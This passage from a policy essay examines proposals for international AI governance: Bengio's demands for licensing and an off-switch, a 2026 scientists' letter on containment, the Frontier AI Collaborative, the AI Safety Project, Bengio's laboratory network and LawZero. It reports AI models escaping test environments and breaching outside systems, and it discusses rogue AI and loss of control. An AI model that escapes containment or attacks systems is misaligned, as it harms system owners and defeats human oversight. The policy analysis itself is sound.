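In August, Bengio wrote to the US advisory committee's working group that the "immediate and primary action" should be talks with China. He hoped these would produce common principles for managing and monitoring AI risks, a procedure for revising them as research advanced, and a commitment not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilize each other's governments and economies. Agreement between the two powers would then make it easier to bring in the G7, other strategic countries and international organizations. Poorer countries would have a reason to sign if they received some of AI's benefits.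 The 2023 paper also considers starting with a small group, either of frontier states or of aligned ones. Bengio would start with the two leading rivals, whose agreement is the hardest to get but would do the most to reduce the competition between them.

In December, Bengio (2023) told a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that developers of potentially catastrophic systems should have to demonstrate that those systems are safe before full training and deployment, much as a drug company must for a new medicine. He said regulators should also hold a secure, one-way off-switch. He wanted international agreements to harmonize such rules as soon as possible and "maybe exclude non-signatories from the AI supply chain". This is a harsher form of the market-access incentive, since a country outside the agreement could lose its supply of chips as well as its foreign customers.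 His "maybe" shows he was less sure of this measure than of the demand for proof.

Bengio accepted that compute thresholds would have to change as AI became more efficient. The training-cost example also assumes that a developer starts from scratch. If anyone can download a very advanced trained model, he warned, turning it into something dangerous may take far less compute than training a new one. He therefore wanted a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether a developer could release such a model openly.

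Bengio returned to several of these demands in his speech at the UN Security Council in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. He urged that no company or country develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers be required to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. He asked for licensing like that in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to examine a developer's precautions. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them.

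The speech calls for international agreements but not a new agency, and it does not specify whether national or international authorities would issue the licenses. Compared with the 2023 testimony, it is more specific about developers' obligations to the public but less specific about institutions.

### The October 2026 letter

Three weeks later Bengio signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), along with 419 other people. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) links it to the escape of an OpenAI model that had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to similar cases that followed. The signatories make three recommendations:

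- Organizations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment, and should at first keep such models disconnected from the internet by default.
- An international body, established in consultation with governments and a wide range of experts, should standardize best practices for alignment and for containment that permits more outside access, such as an internet connection. It should also record and track containment failures.
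- Developers and testers must report security incidents involving containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

Calling such a body a "regulator" overstates its powers. The headline of Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) overstates them further, because the recommendations give the body no power to enforce its standards. They do not mention licensing, inspections or penalties, or specify who would punish a company that failed to report. In the 2023 paper's terms, the signatories want standard-setting combined with compulsory self-reporting, the least intrusive form of monitoring. Their request is much narrower than Bengio's own demands, and that narrower scope may have made it easier for hundreds of researchers in AI and computer security to agree on it.

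The letter's signatories also don't take sides on what caused the incidents. They accept that the incidents can be seen as evidence of poorly aligned models or as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary cybersecurity, and they recommend work on both alignment and cybersecurity. LeCun, who did not sign, attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures, according to Reuters. Someone with that view could still support a registry of failures, since the aviation industry also learns from accidents with ordinary causes.

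### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments have proposed several arrangements but have not agreed on a regulator. China proposed a world AI cooperation organization in July 2025. The United States voted against even the UN's advisory panel, and at home it has relied on voluntary promises. Reuters reported that in September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

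According to BetaKit, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has floated an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and include ways to report incidents. The board, which is still only an idea, would be fairly close to the Governance Organization but have more authority over individual products than the 2023 paper clearly proposes.

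In his Security Council speech, Bengio welcomed that week's statements by Guterres and the leaders of many countries calling for control of frontier AI. Guterres later called in Barbados for a multilateral framework, leaving its powers to be negotiated. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could range from company-commissioned audits to visits by foreign inspectors, and that choice would determine how closely the compact resembled the paper's more intrusive options.

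No worldwide body yet has the power to inspect AI developers or their data centers. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on others for access to the models it tests. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access to their models, Reuters reported. The European Commission has the strongest cross-border powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported. The Commission can use market access as leverage, much as governments do in aviation, but it puts pressure on individual companies and models, and its authority comes from EU law rather than a worldwide agreement.

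## Sharing access and pooling safety research

The last two bodies in the 2023 paper address needs that standards and inspections do not meet. The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI systems and widen access to them, including for poorer countries. The AI Safety Project would research technical methods for making powerful systems reliable and harder to misuse. In the same month, Bengio separately proposed a network of laboratories with some features of both.

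### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues describe the Collaborative as an international partnership between governments and companies. Because advanced systems are so expensive to develop, it might pay existing developers for access to their models, or fund them to develop suitable ones, instead of building its own. It could have either of two purposes.

One aim of the Collaborative would be to serve people whom the market neglects. Language and price are barriers, and companies also restrict how deeply outsiders can work with their models, to stop competitors from copying them. These restrictions can prevent uses that would benefit society but earn little money. The Collaborative would pool funds from member states and development programs, and work with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need.

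The model is Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccine development and negotiates bulk purchases for low-income countries. Gavi uses advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a product at an agreed price if a manufacturer develops one that meets their requirements. Donors could similarly promise to pay for ten million AI tutoring sessions in Hausa from any developer whose system passed an independent test. The developer would bear the risk of failure, and the donors would not need their own AI laboratory.

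An AI tutor is harder to deliver than a vaccine because it requires electricity, a device, usually an internet connection, and a school willing to use it. A school without reliable power might gain more from solar panels. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the obstacles go well beyond access. The Collaborative would also have to support education, infrastructure and local companies, at substantial cost, and they are unsure it would promote development effectively.

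The other purpose, which the paper calls more speculative, is to offer states access in return for accepting rules. A government might receive the Collaborative's models if it regulated its own AI companies more strictly or limited its military use of AI. Like restrictions on compute, this incentive would have the least influence on the countries that lead in AI.

The paper cites two nuclear precedents. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan holds low-enriched uranium that a member state can buy if its normal supply fails. The state can then run its reactors without building enrichment plants, which could also produce material for weapons. The Atomic Development Authority, an international body the United States proposed in 1946, was far more ambitious. It would have owned or managed all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. It was never created, partly because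 the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. A Collaborative that asked states to limit military AI could run into the same dispute over who moves first.

### Sharing protection without spreading danger

The Collaborative might also use its technology to protect its members. It could repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, detect disinformation campaigns, or give experts a head start in studying threats that other AI systems will soon pose. Ho and colleagues think this protection would be especially useful if falling training costs put dangerous models within many people's reach.

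A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software for engineers can find the same flaws for attackers. Ho and colleagues accept that any system capable of meaningful protection may pose an exceptional risk of misuse. The fuel bank avoids this problem because its uranium can run a reactor but cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. General-purpose AI has no equivalent, because its helpful and harmful abilities largely overlap, so the Collaborative would have to control how users access its models instead.

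| What members receive | Advantage | Remaining danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior | Members can run and adapt the model themselves | A member can remove safeguards or pass on copies, and nobody can recall them |
| Query access, meaning members send requests and receive answers | The Collaborative can refuse requests or suspend a user | Users can disguise harmful requests or train an imitation on the answers |
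| Results only, such as software repairs | Members get protection without using the model | A repair can reveal the flaw to people attacking systems that still have it |

As safeguards, the paper proposes a clear mandate, members who understand the risks, and tight security, especially restrictions on moving model weights. The Collaborative might also have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that had already joined a governance regime. Exclusion makes leaks less likely, but it could leave out the rivals whose competition the Collaborative is meant to reduce.

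Supplying only results seems the safest way to protect members. But they would then depend on whoever ran the model, so this arrangement would do little to give a broad coalition control of the technology. The dilemma is milder for a Collaborative that serves neglected populations, which could start with modest systems because a tutor or a crop adviser seldom needs the most powerful model available. A Collaborative intended to stabilize relations between states needs a frontier system and very good security, and Ho and colleagues consider its viability unclear.

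### The AI Safety Project

The Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them compute, engineers and access to advanced models. They would test models for dangerous abilities, develop training methods that reduce those abilities, and work out how to monitor systems in use and respond to accidents. Companies and governments tend to spend too little on such research because everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. A shared project would let them split the cost.

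Ho and colleagues model the Safety Project on CERN, whose member states share the cost of its particle accelerators, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that governments, including rivals, are building together. The Safety Project need not be intergovernmental, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. They expect governments worried about AI risk, such as those of the US and UK in 2023, to start the project with AI companies and civil society groups. Membership should eventually be broad, so that people around the world recognize the research and use it. The project could also follow CERN's model for handling inventions. It would publish its safety findings for everyone, while member states could jointly own other commercially valuable results or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

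The comparison is weaker for equipment. CERN owns the accelerators its physicists use, but companies own most of the models that the Safety Project would want to study. Those companies have good reasons to refuse access. A visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, learn how the company trained it, or clone it by training another model on its answers. Stanford researchers showed in March 2023 that this kind of cloning was feasible by training a small model, Alpaca, on answers from an OpenAI model. A leak could also spread a dangerous system.

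How much access researchers need depends on what they are studying. Query access is enough to develop tests of a model's abilities, or procedures for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behavior. Mechanistic interpretability, which examines how a model computes its answers, requires the weights and the design of the network. Ho and colleagues suggest that this work may not need the latest models, which are the most sensitive. Companies would probably share older models more readily, but researchers could not use them to study behavior that appears only in newer ones. To reduce the remaining risk, Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing up information so that few people see all of it, and reviewing research internally.

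### Moving researchers out of companies

A Safety Project could do harm if it took safety researchers away from the companies building frontier AI. Researchers may do better work close to the systems they are trying to make safe, and companies need their own staff who understand the dangers. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" mainly proposes giving company researchers joint appointments or advisory roles in the project. It also predicts that the problem will shrink if AI safety becomes an established profession separate from research and development, with practitioners who need not be researchers.

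Whether the project gains more than it loses therefore depends largely on whom it recruits. An academic who switches to AI safety because of the project's computers and prestige adds to the total effort. A company researcher who joins adds something only if their work is more useful there or reaches more developers. Joint appointments keep expertise inside the company, but an employer might still restrict what its staff share with colleagues from rival firms. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" says it remains to be seen whether a joint project is the most effective way to make AI safer.

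In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio addressed researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He recalled once minimizing colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing the research he loved. Two weeks earlier, he had told the UN Security Council that the leading companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions". If he is right that competition overrides the efforts of safety staff, the companies lose little when those staff leave. The 2023 paper gave more weight to the possibility that safety staff can still delay a release or fix a serious fault, in which case their departure could make the next model more dangerous.

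Outside critics added little to these objections in 2023, but Bengio's preference for several laboratories over a single center amounts to one more.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio first set out his alternative in his July 2023 testimony and argued for it at length that October in the *Journal of Democracy*. The article is about the threat from rogue AIs, by which he means powerful systems that carry out harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended the harm. He calls for an international network of laboratories to research "safe and defensive AIs". In a blog post about the article, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he presents the network as a "plan B" in case regulation fails to stop every dangerous system.

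The laboratories would develop AI that reliably does what people intend, and countermeasures against AI that does not. Bengio told the Senate subcommittee that neutral, autonomous organizations, ideally non-profit and non-governmental, should lead the work so that commercial or national interests would not compromise it. Auditors could check whether these organizations follow safety rules set by the international community and participating governments.

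In his August statement, Bengio wanted governments to provide most of the money, enough for the laboratories to pool expensive computing equipment and attract talent. The laboratories would resemble academic ones, except that their research would be classified and shared only among them. They would also work closely with member countries' national security agencies, which could help identify threats and deploy defenses such as cybersecurity measures. He suggested a coalition of democracies, "maybe Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

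Bengio preferred a network because laboratories with independent research directions would try more ideas than a single center, and a coalition could recruit talent outside the United States. Spreading the laboratories over several countries would also protect the work if democracy weakened in one of them. In his December statement, he also warned that if one closed AI system were far more capable than all others, an authoritarian takeover, a leak or a loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system) could leave everyone else defenseless. He argued that with several laboratories sharing information, the others could still help if one system went rogue. To limit abuses of power, he suggested a board that included civil society, independent academics and representatives of other countries or the international community.

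| | Frontier AI Collaborative | AI Safety Project | Bengio's network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Widen access to AI, perhaps in return for accepting rules | Research on making AI safer | Develop safe AI and defenses against rogue AI |
| Sites | Not specified | One institution, possibly with staff who also work elsewhere | Several laboratories in different countries |
| Membership | Broad, but may exclude states likely to misuse AI | Led by risk-conscious governments, companies and civil society, later broad | A coalition of democracies |
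| Openness | Shares systems under controls | Publishes safety findings and protects company secrets | Shares classified work only within the network |
| Independence from companies | Low, since companies are partners and suppliers | Limited, since it needs companies' models | High, with non-profit status and mostly public money |

The network is closest to the Safety Project in its research, but its defensive aim also resembles the protective role that the paper gives the Collaborative. The December statement strengthens the resemblance to the Collaborative. By then Bengio was calling the laboratories "Frontier AI labs" and discussing what would happen if one of their own highly capable systems went rogue, which implies that the laboratories would build such systems as well as study them.

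### Objections to the network

Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn how a defense works, but it also stops outside scientists from finding mistakes in it. Companies outside the network might keep selling systems with faults that its researchers already knew how to fix. Bengio's proposal partly avoids this because it would classify only the work on countermeasures, and he also asked for large investments in open safety research, mainly through academic laboratories. Somebody would still have to decide which results counted as countermeasures and which as open safety research, and many would be both. For example, a method for detecting deception in a model could help companies correct their models, but it could also help an attacker design one that escapes detection.

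Leaving out non-democracies could also hinder the agreement on safety standards that Bengio wanted between the United States and China. China could easily mistake a classified AI program linked to Western security agencies for a weapons program. His proposed commitment against using powerful AI in military attacks would help only if China could check that the laboratories were keeping to it, and classification makes checking harder. Admitting China would ease the suspicion but give a rival government access to the defenses. The 2023 paper has a similar problem with excluding states from the Collaborative, and neither proposal has a good solution.

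Bengio wrote in December that until researchers make more progress on controlling AI, governments must not start an AI race and so create the danger they want to avoid. Laboratories that need frontier systems to defend against other frontier systems would have to keep up with the companies, and other governments might respond by funding their own laboratories. The board and the audits could slow the network down but would not bind anyone outside it.

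Having several sites helps more with preserving a defense than with keeping a dangerous system secret. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year. The chance that all five suffer one is about one in three million, so a working defense would almost certainly survive somewhere. But the chance that at least one leaks is about 23%, and since the laboratories share information, one leak could expose the work of all five. Sharing also makes them more likely to adopt the same mistaken method.

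### LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organization in Montréal, in June 2025. It aims to build "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals or acting on its own. As a guardrail for other AI systems, Scientist AI would estimate how likely a proposed action was to cause harm and block the action if the risk exceeded a set limit.

LawZero will build the system without memory or goals, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. LawZero (2025) expects the system to be useful in scientific research and drug discovery because it should generate trustworthy hypotheses instead of imitating what people write.

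On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced joint funding of CAN$300 million (about US$216 million) for LawZero, split between the two governments according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero's announcement (2026) describes a commitment of "up to" that amount, so the final total could be lower. By August 2025, LawZero had raised only a little over US$35 million from philanthropists.

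Germany's half, worth €100 million, will support research and development at a new German site, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin, enlarge its research team, and set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with the data center companies Hypertec and 5C. The combined funding is small by the industry's standards. Ho and colleagues illustrated the cost of staying at the cutting edge in 2023 with a four-year, $5 billion plan by Anthropic, about 23 times the combined funding.

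The funding is part of a partnership between Canada and Germany. In February 2026 they signed a declaration on AI cooperation and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to work with "trusted partners" on advanced technologies, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). At the announcement of the LawZero funding, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said no country could undertake such a project alone and that the two were forming an alliance to develop AI "with our values", Unternehmen-Heute reported. Such an alliance could grow into a coalition like the one Bengio described in 2023, but funding a single organization in two countries is a much smaller undertaking.

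LawZero shares several features with Bengio's network. It is a non-profit with public funding from more than one democracy, it will work in two countries, and it is developing AI as a defense against other AI. Like the Safety Project, it will have its own compute and an international research team. It depends less on companies than the Safety Project would, because it is building its own system, but companies would still have to cooperate before Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for their models.

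LawZero lacks the network's variety because it is a single organization whose two sites share one main technical approach. If Scientist AI does not work, no other laboratory in the organization is pursuing a different idea. LawZero's board consists of individuals, including Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, rather than representatives of states. It also does not have the Collaborative's task of bringing AI to countries that lack it.

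LawZero's independence from governments is also less certain than its independence from companies. BetaKit reports that it chose non-profit status to insulate itself from market and government pressures. But two governments have now promised it several times what its private donors gave. Solomon welcomed the investment as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity" and build AI "on Canadian terms". In 2023 Bengio wanted multilateral oversight to keep such national interests from compromising the research.
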